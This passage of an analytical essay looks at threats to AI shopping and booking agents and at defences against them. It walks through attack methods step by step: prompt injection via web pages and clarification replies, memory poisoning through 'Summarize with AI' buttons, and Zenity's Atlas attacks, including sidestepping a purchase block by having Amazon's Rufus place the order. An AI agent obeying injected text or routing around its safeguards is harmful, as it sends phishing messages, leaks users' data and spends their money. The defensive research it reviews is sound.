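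Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different tasks for different ones. They also tested each defence alone, while a company might combine several. However, they report that their attacks still got through when they stacked detectors.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that withstands an automated attacker may therefore still fail against a person who tries something unusual.

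Machines can also generate unusual tactics. In *Magentic Marketplace*, frontier models mostly resisted familiar sales tricks. Another Microsoft Research group, which included some of the same researchers, tested stranger tactics in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, May 2026). They used 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many unrelated to commerce, to generate about 30,000 negotiating tactics for an agent buying coffee beans. One tactic cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price at $2 a bean. Another claimed that a neural network in the buyer's wallet could not mathematically offer more than $3.

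Each bean was worth $4 to the seller's agent, so any lower price was a loss.

| Seller's model | Buyer's tactics | Negotiations in which the seller took a loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None supplied | 0% of 1,000 |
| GPT-5 | Generated from Wikipedia | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generated from Wikipedia | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Generated from Wikipedia | 17.1% |

The models generally resisted conventional tactics such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training covers the tricks that work on people, so models haven't learned to resist tricks that no person would fall for. This is a hypothesis, and they report no test of the tactics on human sellers.

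The 0.5% loss rate is an average over thousands of tactics, most of which presumably failed. An adversary would keep using the ones that worked, so their success rate when repeated matters more, and the researchers don't report it.

### Budgets and repairs

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources breaking it would take. Real adversaries care about the resources an attack requires, and developers can repair a weakness after someone exploits it. A system may therefore be secure in practice without any proof that it is.

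Suppose a booking site pays $1 for each attempt to find wording that makes agents choose flight A, and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working. The search costs $200 on average. The wording then works on half the agents that read the page and earns the site an extra $20 each time, or $10 per agent on average, so the site breaks even after 20 agents. It loses $100 if the agents' developer fixes the weakness after ten agents have read the page, and makes $9,800 if the fix comes after 1,000.

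A defence that lets through one attempt in 200 can be enough if repairs are quick, or if an attack works only on a single user. It offers much less protection against an attack that the adversary can reuse unnoticed for months.

Developers can also look for attacks before adversaries do. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training in which an attacking model and the models it attacks improve together. The defenders became steadily more resistant to prompt injection on tests kept out of their training, and trained attackers produced stronger defenders than untrained ones. This is evidence that defences can generalise, which the Go defences mostly failed to do. But training a new attacker against the finished model would be a harder test, because the Go programs also did well until someone trained a new opponent against the finished version.

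Some systems are secure even though an attacker knows exactly how they work, because breaking them would take more computing power than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues point out that a defence isn't secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours. It might still protect a user whose account is worth less than it costs to run the cluster for a day.

### What a test can support

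A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A failed one shows only that this attacker, with this much effort, did not find one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do for a defence is to try hard to break it and fail. The result is a bound on what a particular kind of attacker can achieve, and it means little unless the tester states these conditions:

- What the attacker knows. Knowing the design of MELON raised the success rate from 76% to 95%.
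- How often he can try. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests, unaltered, and it complied with none of them on the first attempt. After 100 responses to each, a language model acting as judge counted at least one success for half of the requests.
- What counts as success. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into less widely used languages, 96.0% of the attacks succeeded if any answer without a standard refusal counted. Their language-model judge, which also assessed how specific and convincing the answers were, put the figure at 2.7%.
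- Who or what does the attacking, since people and automated searches find different weaknesses.

With those conditions fixed, ordinary statistics apply again. If 3,000 independent attempts by one kind of attacker all fail, we can be 95% confident that this kind of attacker succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at each of many similar tasks could still break up to about 10% of them. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who learns from failures, so a tester who expects one has to let the test attacker learn too, and report how much effort the learning took.

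Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by the computing power needed to train an opponent that wins. The cost of an attack is more useful to a deployer than its success rate alone, because she can compare it with how much a thief could gain by exploiting the agent. If finding a successful attack costs $200, that will deter someone who can take $20 from the agent once, but not someone who can take $5,000.

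## How adversaries exploit uncertainty about the user's wishes

A vague request makes it easier for an adversary to find wording that misleads the user's agent, because more instructions can pass as part of the task. This is one of four ways in which uncertainty about what a user wants makes her agent easier to exploit, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| What is uncertain | How an adversary can use it | Evidence |
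|---|---|---|
| What the task includes | Presents a hostile instruction as a step in the task | Measured, with effects of very different sizes |
| What the agent has learned about the user | Plants false preferences in its memory | Attempts counted and attacks demonstrated, but no measured effect on users |
| How much to tell a seller | Draws out her preferences and raises the price | Leaks measured in a simulation, higher prices only argued |
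| What the user will come to want | Shapes the options and explanations she sees | Argued |

### Instructions that could be part of the job

Suppose that one in a hundred emails asking for a payment is fraudulent. If a user asks her agent to summarize her inbox, it can refuse every payment request and she loses nothing. If she asks it to deal with the items in her inbox, refusing every request would leave 99 real bills unpaid for every fraud it stopped. Checking whether an instruction serves the user's task no longer helps, since paying a bill and paying a fraudster both look like dealing with an item. The agent needs other evidence, such as whether she has paid that account before.

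Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much this matters. Their program rewrites injections by trial and error until they work against a given agent and defence. They sorted users' tasks into three groups:

- Fully specified: the user gives the action and its details, such as the amount to pay and the account.
- Parameters open: she gives the action but leaves the details to the content, as in "pay the bill in this file".
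- Action open: she names no action and tells the agent to do whatever the content says.

In the coding and shopping tests, attacks succeeded much more often on action-open tasks, where what the user wants done depends on content the agent reads. The highest success rate on these tasks was 77.8% in both tests, compared with 25.4% for coding and 15.3% for shopping when the task was fully specified. A set of everyday tasks did not show this pattern. The attacker in these tests didn't know what any particular user had asked for, so he needed one injection that would work across several requests. Action-open tasks make that much easier because the user has already told the agent to act on what it reads.

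The difference was smaller in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Attack success fell from 42.9% with the vaguest instructions to 36.0% with the most specific for GPT-5.6-Luna, and from 50.0% to 44.0% for Qwen3.8-27B. The vaguest instructions in that study let untrusted content determine a value, whereas Ma and colleagues' action-open tasks let it determine the whole action. This may explain the smaller effect, and suggests that the main danger is letting untrusted content determine the action.

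Vagueness also makes some defences less useful. In one defence from the same study, the agent writes its plan before it sees the screen. No attack got past this defence, but the agent completed only 37.3% or 64.0% of the specific tasks, depending on the model. It completed almost none of the vague tasks, because it couldn't plan around details that the user hadn't given.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". It says that wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent, and that narrower requests make attacks harder without eliminating the risk. In one of OpenAI's own tests, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but her agent came across a planted email and sent her resignation to the chief executive instead. Resigning was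 plainly not part of the task, so an attack can succeed even when the request is clear.

Following the advice also requires the kind of full, clear instructions that Ellis and Huang's subjects struggled to write, and adding detail doesn't always help. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) studied deployers' standing instructions to models that filter phishing emails. For one kind of phishing, filtering with a general prompt caught 26.3 percentage points more of the attacks than filtering with a prompt focused on senders and links. Models that followed instructions closely were easier to exploit when those instructions covered only part of the problem.

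### Trusting the answer to a question

Asking the user to clarify a vague request gives attackers another opening if they can insert text into the reply. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 728 combinations of a task and an attack. They removed one necessary detail from each task, such as a recipient or a date, so the agent had to ask for it. The reply supplied the detail along with a hostile instruction. For comparison, they gave the agent the complete request and put the same instruction in a tool's output.

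| Model | Attack success with a complete request | Attack success when the agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Delivering the attack through the reply mattered more than the agent having an unresolved question. When Sehwag and colleagues separated the two factors, the first consistently raised the attack's success rate, while the second had mixed effects across models. The agents apparently trusted the reply because they had asked for it. A filter adapted to this situation reduced the attack's success rate against Gemini only to 27.0%.

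These figures don't mean that an agent becomes 15 times easier to attack whenever it asks a question. If the user types her answer directly into the agent's own app, an attacker has no obvious way to add to it. He has a better chance if the reply passes through email or a shared document, or if she pastes in a message she hasn't read closely. But the experiment covered only one missing detail and one question, and Sehwag and colleagues expect longer exchanges to give attackers more opportunities.

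### A newsletter, a tablet and two assistants

Zenity, a firm that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated the problem on commercial products in August 2026. It calls the technique "intent collision", meaning that the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's agentic browser. The first worked like this:

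1. The user asks Atlas to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in a thread on X.
2. A comment that the attacker has planted in the thread leads the agent to his website.
3. The website presents the actions he wants as steps needed to complete the sign-up.
4. Atlas opens the user's WhatsApp account and sends a phishing message to all her contacts.

The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter and left the steps to the website's instructions. Atlas had several safeguards, including a check on whether the user intended to act on a sensitive site. Zenity's researchers got past that check by tying the hostile steps more closely to her request. Like the agent, the check had to infer what she would accept as part of signing up.

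In the second attack, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. A limit in the browser's code stopped Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, and the researchers tried for a couple of days to get around it without success. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus did so, although nobody had injected anything into it, because it treated a request from the customer's account as the customer's own wish.

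OpenAI and Zenity disagree about whether the problem has a fix. Zenity Labs reported both attacks in January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged in February that prompt injection poses "meaningful risks" for agents. Zenity says there is no patch, because an agentic browser exists to read content and act on it. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also describes the findings as unpatched. But an OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in The Indian Express's *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, said the company had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue. The spokesperson added that OpenAI would retire Atlas on August 9 and had extended the protections to the browser features in its new ChatGPT app.

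Both could be right, since an update can stop these two attacks without removing the underlying weakness. The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible against what Zenity considers the best-protected browser it has tested, but neither company gives a success rate from before or after the update.

### False preferences in memory

An agent that remembers what a user likes doesn't have to ask her each time. Memory poisoning exploits this by planting false facts or instructions in the agent's memory. According to Microsoft (2026), an assistant then treats the planted text as the user's own preferences. Microsoft's researchers found ordinary companies attempting this to promote themselves:

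1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website.
2. A visitor who clicks the button opens her own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in.
3. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company in later conversations.

The hostile text arrives in the box where the user normally types, so a system that ranks instructions by their source would give it the user's authority.

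Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, such as health and finance. Free software makes the buttons easy to add. These are only attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether anyone bought something different as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier in its own Copilot no longer occur.

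Better inference doesn't protect an agent working from false records. In the earlier example, one genuine booking left the agent 73% sure that the user's *w* was $40, so it chose flight B. Two planted records, each showing that she had taken the cheaper flight in the same kind of choice, would lower that figure to 28%. Even an agent that applied Bayes' rule perfectly would then book A, and a user whose *w* was $40 would lose $190.

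Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes a similar attack on browsing history, which agents can also use to learn about their users. A single click let the researchers add invented entries, and agents treated these as facts about the user. On Atlas, such entries led the agent to give the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. Zenity says they can also steer recommendations. These are demonstrations too, with no success rates.

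A false preference stored by an assistant can affect every similar booking until someone deletes it, whereas a lie on a fare page affects just the agents that read that page. Many assistants let users view and delete stored entries, which helps when an entry praises a company the user has never heard of. But she could easily overlook "prefers the lowest fare", since she might have said it herself.

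### What a seller can do with a preference

A user can also lose money because her agent knows what she wants and tells the seller. Telling him has advantages. If he learns that her *w* is $40, he might suggest a direct flight at $1,750, which would be $20 better for her than B. But he can also calculate how much she would pay for B:

- Flight A has a true cost of 1,400 + 14 × 40, or $1,960.
- Flight B's layover costs her 3 × 40, or $120.
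- B is therefore better for her at any fare below 1,960 − 120, or $1,840.

The seller can raise B's fare from $1,650 to just under $1,840 and still make the sale. The user gets the right flight but loses nearly all of its $190 advantage over A.

If he didn't know her *w*, raising the fare would be riskier, because at $1,800 he would lose every buyer whose *w* is below about $36. Knowing her *w* gains him little if another airline sells a similar flight for $1,650, or if he has to charge everyone the same fare. The danger is greatest when a seller has few rivals and can negotiate each price. An agent choosing between listed fares can compare them itself without revealing *w*. It has to reveal more when it asks a seller to put together something new, such as a whole trip.

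*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which an assistant with access to a user's emails, calendar, purchases and medical data planned a trip with an outside travel agency's agent. The agency was honest in some runs, but in others it tried to obtain private data, sell unnecessary extras or get the assistant to change the user's calendar.

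With an honest agency, the assistant rarely shared sensitive data, apart from health information such as allergies, which can matter when booking restaurants. A dishonest agency got much more by making its questions sound relevant, for instance by asking about past purchases, supposedly to tailor the activities. The table shows how often the assistant leaked the information the agency wanted.

| Data the agency wanted | Basic assistant | Assistant warned to stick to the task | Assistant with firewalls |
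|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 70% | 35% | 0% |
| Past purchases | 42% | 32% | 2% |
| Past trips | 42% | 15% | 0% |
| Access code for a hotel booking | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Events in the calendar | 25% | 10% | 0% |

A seller could use previous trips and purchases to estimate *w*. Warning the assistant helped, but it still leaked purchase history in about a third of runs.

The firewalls are language models that filter what passes between the user's data, the assistant and the agency. Their rules come from earlier simulated conversations.

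- The data firewall reduces the user's records to what the trip requires before the assistant sees them. The assistant might learn about a gluten intolerance but not the user's prescriptions. This firewall never reads the agency's messages, so the agency can't talk it into releasing more.
- The trajectory firewall checks the assistant's decisions against rules about matters such as the budget, and has it try again if it breaks one.
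- The input firewall turns the agency's messages into a plain list of options, dates, costs and requests, and removes its arguments for them.

The first two firewalls produced the results in the table. They also stopped an attack that exploited the limits of the user's instruction. She had asked the assistant to cancel her events during the week of the trip, and the agency tried to get it to also delete events on the day before or after. This worked on the basic assistant 45% of the time and on the warned assistant 22%. It never worked with the firewalls, because the data firewall hid events outside the trip's dates.

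Selling extras was harder to prevent. The agency stayed within the user's budget but used up money she had wanted for activities and restaurants. The warned assistant bought an average of 1.35 extra packages from a dishonest agency, compared with 0.18 from an honest one. With all three firewalls, the average from the dishonest agency fell to 0.40.

The study was small, with four invented users and 40 runs per condition, all on GPT-4o, and a language model judged the results. Abdelnabi and colleagues also did not train new attacks against the finished firewalls. Nasr and colleagues broke other defences whose reported attack success rates were near zero, so the zeros in the table may not hold against an adversary who studies the system. The agency could neither lie about prices nor change them, so the study measured leaks but not how much more the user would pay because of them. The claim that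 a seller would use leaked information to charge more rests on the incentive in the flight example.

A filter can also help the seller overcharge the user. Suppose it replaces a *w* of $40 with "no layovers over five hours". The seller now knows that the filter rules out A, so he may ask more than $1,840 for B. If her agent treats the limit as strict, it will pay, even though she would have been better off choosing A than buying B above $1,840.

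### Shaping an undecided user's preferences

If the user has not decided what an hour of layover is worth to her, an adversary can influence the answer before the agent learns it. Psychologists' work on constructed preferences suggests that the way a layover is described could have this effect. Her agent might ask whether she minds a 14-hour layover and pass on a booking site's description of the airport. A site that earns more on A might mention the airport's gardens, showers and quiet rooms, while a site that sells B might mention travellers asleep on the floor. Both descriptions may be true. Her *w* could be $10 after reading the first and $40 after reading the second, and in either case an honest agent would book the flight that fits her answer.

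Most safeguards would miss this, because neither site contains an instruction to the agent or a false claim that the agent could check. Asking the user to confirm the purchase wouldn't help either, because she now wants that flight.

Abdelnabi and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect, but they tested agents rather than people. Adding the input firewall, which removes the agency's arguments, lowered the average number of extra packages from 0.50 to 0.40, and the average number of times the assistant chose something other than the cheapest option from 0.60 to 0.30. A seller's explanations can therefore change what an agent buys even when its user's goal is fixed. Microsoft argues that people easily accept what an assistant confidently tells them, but gives no figures.

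Sellers tried to shape what customers want long before agents existed, and an agent might reduce their influence by comparing several sites and describing each flight in neutral language. But a shopper who reads an advertisement knows that the seller wrote it. If the same claims reach her in her agent's summary, she may take them for independent advice.

The harm would be hard to measure because there is no earlier *w* to compare her choice with. An experiment could randomly show users either the seller's wording or a neutral list, then ask them after the trip whether they would choose the same flight again. If those who saw the seller's wording regretted their choice more often, that would be evidence that the wording had steered them away from what they would otherwise have wanted.

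## Limiting what a deployed agent may do

A deployer, the person or company that puts an agent to work, can rarely be sure that the agent has understood its user or that nobody has misled it. The deployer can still limit the damage from a mistake by restricting the agent's authority. Most common restrictions help more with either misunderstanding or deception than with the other.

| Limit | If the agent misreads the user | If someone misleads the agent | Main cost |
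|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Stops only expensive mistakes | Limits stolen money, but not leaked data | Can rule out the better option |
| Reversible actions | Help if the user notices in time | Help if she notices, but leaks are permanent | Refundable fares cost more |
| Narrow account access | Little help, and it can hide useful evidence | Strong protection | The agent can do fewer tasks |
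| Approval | Helps if she sees the alternatives | Helps if she reads the request | Time and attention |
| Signed payment mandate | Enforces only what she thought to state | Stops altered purchases | Sellers and banks must support it |

### Caps, refunds and narrow access

Suppose the user sets a cap of $1,700 for her flight. If her *w* is $40 and the agent books A, the cap doesn't prevent her $190 loss, because both flights fit under it. A thief who takes control of the agent can steal at most $1,700 if the cap covers total spending. If it covers each payment separately, he can steal more by paying himself several times. A cap of $1,500 would protect her better against the thief, but it would also rule out flight B and force the agent to make the $190 mistake.

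A cap works only if the model can't bypass it. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a gateway outside the model that gives each request its own permissions, including a budget, and checks them at every tool call. The deployer can also revoke them. On two benchmarks, the whole system lowered the attack success rate for every model tested, and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4. These results don't show how much the budget contributed.

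Reversible actions help only if someone notices the mistake. In an earlier example, an agent that was 60% sure that *w* was $40 expected to lose $56 by booking B without asking. Suppose the airline sells a refundable version of B for $30 more, and flight A stays available at the same price. If the user always notices a wrong booking in time, the refund option saves her $56 on average and is worth buying. If she notices only half the time, it saves her $28 on average, which is less than it costs. If a page falsely lists B as sold out, she sees no sign of a mistake. Other mistakes can't be reversed even if she notices them, such as the agent sending her medical records to a stranger.

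Narrow access reduces what an adversary can reach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends designing around the same gap. It endorses a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model reading a stranger's email would then have no more access than the stranger.

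Applied strictly, the rule would bar an agent from using the user's card as soon as it opened a booking site. It would also make elicitation harder, because the best evidence of her *w* is her calendar and past bookings, which are private data that an agent reading strangers' pages shouldn't see.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, try to fit the agent's access to each task instead. A language model drafts short-lived permissions from the request and other sources, and a fixed program checks them before any action takes effect. This works best when the request is clear. A vague request such as "Deal with my inbox" could justify almost any permission, so the deployer has to choose between an agent that can do too much and one that can't finish the job.

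### Approving without reading

Requiring the user's approval before a consequential action can address both obstacles. A user who sees "Flight A, $1,400, 14-hour layover" next to flight B can refuse A, whether the agent chose it because it misunderstood her preferences or because a website misled it. If the screen shows only "Pay $1,400?", she doesn't have the information she needs to object.

The best data on how people handle approvals come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. This suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to one command in a series, although the plans may also be wrong more often.

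A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers:

1. Each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests.
2. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.
3. They recorded whether the tester refused, and gave the same command to a classifier, a separate automated check that decides whether to block an action.

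Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked it 89% of the time. Testers' refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. But they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so reducing fatigue by asking for approval less often would solve only a small part of the problem. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Using both checks would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, hardly more than the classifier alone, and missed 110.

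The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than real users. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Neither result shows how well people check purchases. A shopper is spending her own money, and she can understand an itinerary more easily than a programmer can foresee what a long command will do.

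The blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts evidence that this pattern is older than language models. In a 1999 flight simulation, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems that the aid failed to report, while people without one missed 3%. The post also cites an analysis of more than 11,000 reviews of agent-written code, in which approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on specific lines fell by 22% as reviewers gained experience. Some of that change could be justified trust, if the agents' work was good.

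Many programmers had already stopped reading approval requests, and in Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. In August 2026 the company made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

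A classifier makes errors too. When the safety firm Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks, the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. It also does little for preference elicitation, because it checks for destructive or unauthorised actions, and flight A is an ordinary purchase that the user appears to have requested.

### A signature in place of a click

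Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the user's approval in a signed document called a mandate. If the user is present, she signs the exact purchase and price. If she isn't, she signs conditions in advance, such as a trip's route, dates and maximum fare, and the agent may buy only what meets them. The signature is cryptographic, so a seller or bank can detect any later change to the terms.

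Mandates would help against attacks like the one in which Atlas changed a delivery address and Amazon's assistant placed the order. If the user had to sign a mandate that included the address, the attacker would need her signature as well as control of her agent. The signed mandate also provides a record that helps if the bank, the seller and the user later disagree about who should bear a loss.

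But a signature proves only that she agreed to the terms. If she signs for "the cheapest flight to Washington, up to $1,700", flight A satisfies the mandate. So does a flight whose layover is misstated on the airline's page, unless she thought to set a maximum layover. And a user who has to sign for every small purchase may come to sign as automatically as programmers approve commands.

### CaMeL, step by step

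The limits described so far apply to an agent that may already be following an attacker's instructions. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is designed to prevent an agent from following instructions in outside text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025. It uses two language models and an ordinary program, the interpreter, which is the only part that can use tools. Suppose a user writes, "Email my sister the arrival time from my flight confirmation."

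1. Plan: the first model sees the user's request but none of her emails. It writes a short program that finds the confirmation, extracts the arrival time, looks up the sister's address in the user's contacts and sends the message.
2. Read: the interpreter runs the program. When it needs the arrival time, it gives the email to the second model, which has no tools. A hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox may fool this model, but all the model can do is return a wrong arrival time.
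3. Track: the interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything it computes from a value keeps that value's tags.
4. Check: before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that the design needs its last two steps because the fixed plan stops an injection from adding an action, but an attacker could still change the data an action uses. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the user's task requires the agent to take a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its "untrusted" tag up to the send command, so a policy can block the agent from sending anything private there.

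These protections make some tasks impossible. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in that benchmark.

Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for pop-ups and pages it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears. Their plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. The resulting agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, though some small open models did better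 with the method than without it.

Another extension covers agents that delegate to other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group of three agents can leak private data even when CaMeL protects each one. In the researchers' attack, one agent fetched a text containing an injection and treated it as data. A second agent pasted a summary of that text into its request to a third, which read the whole request as its user's instruction and sent private data to the attacker. The researchers' fix is to keep instructions and data in separate channels between agents as well. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. The standard attacks in the benchmark therefore rarely exploited the gap, although the researchers' own attack did. The extra separation prevented agents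 from completing some tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes a purpose-built language to replace the restricted Python used by CaMeL's interpreter, because features inherited from Python make it hard to guarantee in advance where data will flow.

### What a protected plan leaves open

CaMeL doesn't check whether the outside data are true, so a page that falsely lists B as sold out can still lead the agent to book A. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this "judgment manipulation".

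False data can also determine which branch of a plan an agent follows. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. Their agent had a legitimate branch for closing cookie banners, so it clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Policies do little to prevent this, since the screen position of a click doesn't reveal its effect. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or asking a second model, catches some of these attacks, but the researchers found ways to fool both checks.

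CaMeL also has trouble with vague requests. If a user asks her agent to do whatever an email requires, the planner would have to read the email to know the steps, which CaMeL forbids. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge this limit for designs of this kind. The planner can also write a secure plan for the wrong goal. Given "the cheapest flight", it may write a program that sorts by fare and books the first result. CaMeL will then protect that plan from tampering, but it won't correct for the user's badly written request.

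### Two powers out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted content, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. An attacker trying to steal something usually needs all three to inject an instruction, reach the target and send it out.

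| What she gives up | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Acting without supervision | Search with the user's data and propose a booking for her to confirm |
| Private data | Search any site and fill in forms, without her logins or card |
| Untrusted content | Use her card to book, but only through sources the deployer trusts |

In its travel assistant example, Meta chooses the first option and also restricts which web addresses the assistant can visit. Most shopping agents need all three properties, so under the rule they still need human approval. Meta concedes that users may approve actions without checking them, and that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for background work. It is looking into having other agents provide oversight in such cases.

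Meta's rule is easy to apply and doesn't require a special interpreter. CaMeL can allow all three properties in one session because it controls how data move between them, but it can do only what its planner included in the plan. Neither design protects a user from false information or from her own vague request. Meta says its rule doesn't cover misinformation or an agent's ordinary mistakes.

### How much autonomy agents have

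Most deployers in 2025 tightly limited what their agents could do on their own. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers from July to October of that year and kept the answers about 86 systems in use or on trial. In the 60 answers about how many steps an agent took before a person intervened, the number was at most ten in 68% and fewer than five in 47%. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, of which 16 had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance and only one let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment.

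Many of the limits in this section appeared in the interviews. Some agents could read a live system but not change it, and others had the same access rights as the employee they served. Agents for outside customers often needed approval at critical steps. The teams adopted these limits mainly to make their agents reliable, and told the researchers that quality currently came before security. Since 52% of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, many may have faced few adversaries. The sample drew disproportionately on the researchers' own networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as lasting estimates.

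Programming agents work alone for much longer. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which the longest unsupervised sessions exceeded 40 minutes. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, provided they notice the problem before the action is complete.

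An agent's mistakes are unusually easy to fix in code, because a programmer can test it, keep earlier versions and undo most changes. Long coding sessions are therefore weak evidence of whether people would let an agent spend 40 minutes buying flights.

### Websites, platforms and the law

An agent may lack authority for reasons unrelated to its judgement. Alex Imas and Andrey Fradkin give three in their January 2026 analysis, reported by PPC Land.

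The first barrier is that travel sites are designed for people. Prices appear only after a click, and seat maps change while the customer is choosing. Imas and Fradkin watched ChatGPT Atlas try to book a flight. The attempt was confused, took much longer than a person would need, and ended in errors. Agents can sometimes overcome this barrier already. In Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI turns searches to sales*, a reporter describes how Perplexity's Comet completed a booking on Southwest's website, where he was already logged in. One success doesn't show that an agent is reliable, but machine-readable pages and better models should both help.

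Platforms also have reasons to keep agents out. Many earn money from advertisements and sponsored listings, which an agent might ignore, and their terms often forbid "robots". Imas and Fradkin expect them to offer "bowling-shoe agents" instead. Just as a bowling alley rents out its own shoes, the platform supplies the only agent that customers may use on its site. Such an agent would navigate the site easily, but it would work for a company that profits from what the user buys. Imas and Fradkin's claim that agents can compare offers without position bias is too optimistic, since the shop-page experiments found that models strongly favoured certain positions. This bias still threatens the way platforms sell space, because advertisers can't yet exploit it reliably.

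In the United States, the law gives platforms a way to enforce these bans. A federal appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that continuing to use a site after its owner has explicitly prohibited it is unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nobody has settled whether a user's right to log in extends to their agent. Imas and Fradkin propose that users should have a right to send an agent wherever they may go themselves, if the agent uses their credentials, follows their directions, identifies itself as an AI system and collects only the data it needs. Under their proposal, platforms could still set security standards.

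I expect the first barrier to shrink without anyone's permission, but the other two depend on companies and courts. Legal access would not solve either main obstacle, preference elicitation or adversarial environments. It could increase the damage they cause, because an agent allowed on every site can spend money on every site.

### Whether the obstacles will last

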